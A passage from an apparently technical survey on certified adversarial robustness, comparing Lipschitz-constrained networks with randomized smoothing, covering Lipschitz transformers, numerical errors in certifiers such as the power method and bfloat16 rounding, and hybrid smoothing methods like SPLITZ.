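The difference matters most when the output is large, as in segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) certified 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images of street scenes in less than 0.1 seconds each. They report that this is about 600 times faster than smoothing with comparable certificates.

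Their method also limits how many pixels' predictions a single attack can change. Suppose L = 1 and three pixels have certified radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2. Changing the first two predictions requires changing the scores by at least √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so an attack of size 0.49 can change at most one of the three. Sorting the pixels by radius and adding up the squared radii, smallest first, gives the worst case for the whole image in a single pass.

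Hu and colleagues argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more noisy copies. The second claim is overstated, because with 100,000 copies, reducing the allowed error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Speed is therefore a stronger reason to choose a Lipschitz network than avoiding sampling error. If a system can take several seconds per image, smoothing currently certifies more.

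### Transformers

Ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so a Lipschitz transformer needs modified parts. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product between tokens with the negative squared distance. This makes attention Lipschitz, but the bound on its Lipschitz constant grows with sequence length.

LipsFormer, a 2023 vision transformer by Xianbiao Qi and others, replaces the dot product with a scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between tokens, not their length. It also replaces layer normalisation with a step that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and scales down each block before adding it to the residual connection. Newhouse and colleagues point out that LipsFormer doesn't constrain its weight matrices during training, so its Lipschitz constant can still grow. They add that its official code sets ε, normally a small positive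 constant, to 0 in one normalisation step, which may leave no finite bound.

Newhouse and colleagues constrained the weights throughout training, with the help of an optimiser called Muon. Each Muon update has a spectral norm of at most the learning rate η. Weight decay first multiplies the weights by 1 − λη, so a matrix with norm w has a norm of at most

w(1 − λη) + η

after the update. If w is at most 1/λ, so is this expression. A decay of λ = 0.1 therefore keeps the norm at or below 10 if it starts there. AdamW, the usual optimiser, has no such limit on the spectral norm of its updates.

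In a test on language models, a transformer with 145 million weights and a Lipschitz bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, while an unconstrained baseline reached 39.4%. Matching the baseline required loosening the bound to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large for a useful certificate.

In use, the network was much less steep than that. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The weight constraints may therefore help keep training stable even when the bound doesn't guarantee robustness. These results concern text, so they don't show how well a constrained vision transformer would classify images. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

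### Errors in the certifier

A certificate with no sampling error can still be false if the program computes the Lipschitz constant incorrectly. Brau and colleagues describe a study in which James Tobler and others wrote a certifier for this kind of network and proved it correct in Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs. In the process, they found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference implementation. In one demonstration, the implementation certified a network on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than the certificates allowed.

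A common weakness is that the power method, which AutoLip uses to estimate spectral norms by repeated multiplication, approaches the true norm from below. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has norm 2, but successive estimates starting from the vector (0.1, 1) are 1.01, 1.19, 1.78 and 1.98. Stopping early makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. If the estimates for fifty layers are each 2% too low, the certified radius is 2.7 times the correct value.

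Gram iteration, described in an earlier section, approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix with the product of its transpose and itself, and computes each bound from the sum of the squared entries. For the same matrix, the successive bounds are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. Stopping early only makes the certified radius smaller than necessary.

Brau and colleagues extend the warning to LipNeXt, because whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic used throughout training. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, which has only 8 significant bits, so rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. A careful certifier would compute an upper bound on each layer's norm from the final weights and also allow for rounding in the forward pass.

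### Smoothing a Lipschitz network

One can combine the two approaches by using a Lipschitz network as the base classifier for smoothing. As an earlier section explained, smoothed scores change more slowly if the base scores can't jump. If a base score lies between 0 and 1 and has a constant L, Delattre and colleagues' bound on the smoothed constant is

L × P(|Z| ≤ 1/(2Lσ)),

where Z is a standard normal number. This is never larger than L or the usual smoothing bound of 0.399/σ. The combination helps most when those two are equal. With L = 1 and σ = 0.399, each method alone gives a bound of 1, and together they give 0.79. The certified radius is then about 27% larger for the same margin.

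Delattre and colleagues tested a small network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 5 on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.25, the certificate from the network's own constant covered 27.2% of the pictures, the smoothing certificate covered 28.2%, and the combined one covered 39.1%. All three certificates divide a margin by a Lipschitz constant. The sharper radius based on Φ⁻¹ would raise the smoothing figure, because it certifies more when the vote is lopsided. The combined method also needs 10,000 noisy copies of each picture, so it lacks the speed and certainty of a single pass.

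A smooth base network also makes the average easier to estimate. Under noise with standard deviation σ, the variance of a score is at most σ²L². With L = 1 and σ = 0.25, this is 0.0625, a quarter of the maximum variance of a vote that is either 0 or 1. Delattre and colleagues therefore average the network's probabilities instead of counting votes, and use a confidence bound that is tighter when the variance is low.

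They applied this idea to the ImageNet system with the diffusion denoiser, choosing for each image the conversion from scores to probabilities that gave the largest radius. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 51.55% to 53.85%. However, the system might choose a different conversion for an altered image, which the certificate doesn't cover. Choosing a noise level for each image has the same problem.

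SPLITZ, a 2024 method by Meiyu Zhong and Ravi Tandon, divides the network in two. It limits the Lipschitz constant of the first half and adds the smoothing noise between the halves, much as PixelDP could. If smoothing certifies a radius of 1.16 for the input to the second half, and the first half has a constant of 0.5, the certified radius for the image is 2.32. With a constant of 5, it would be 0.23.
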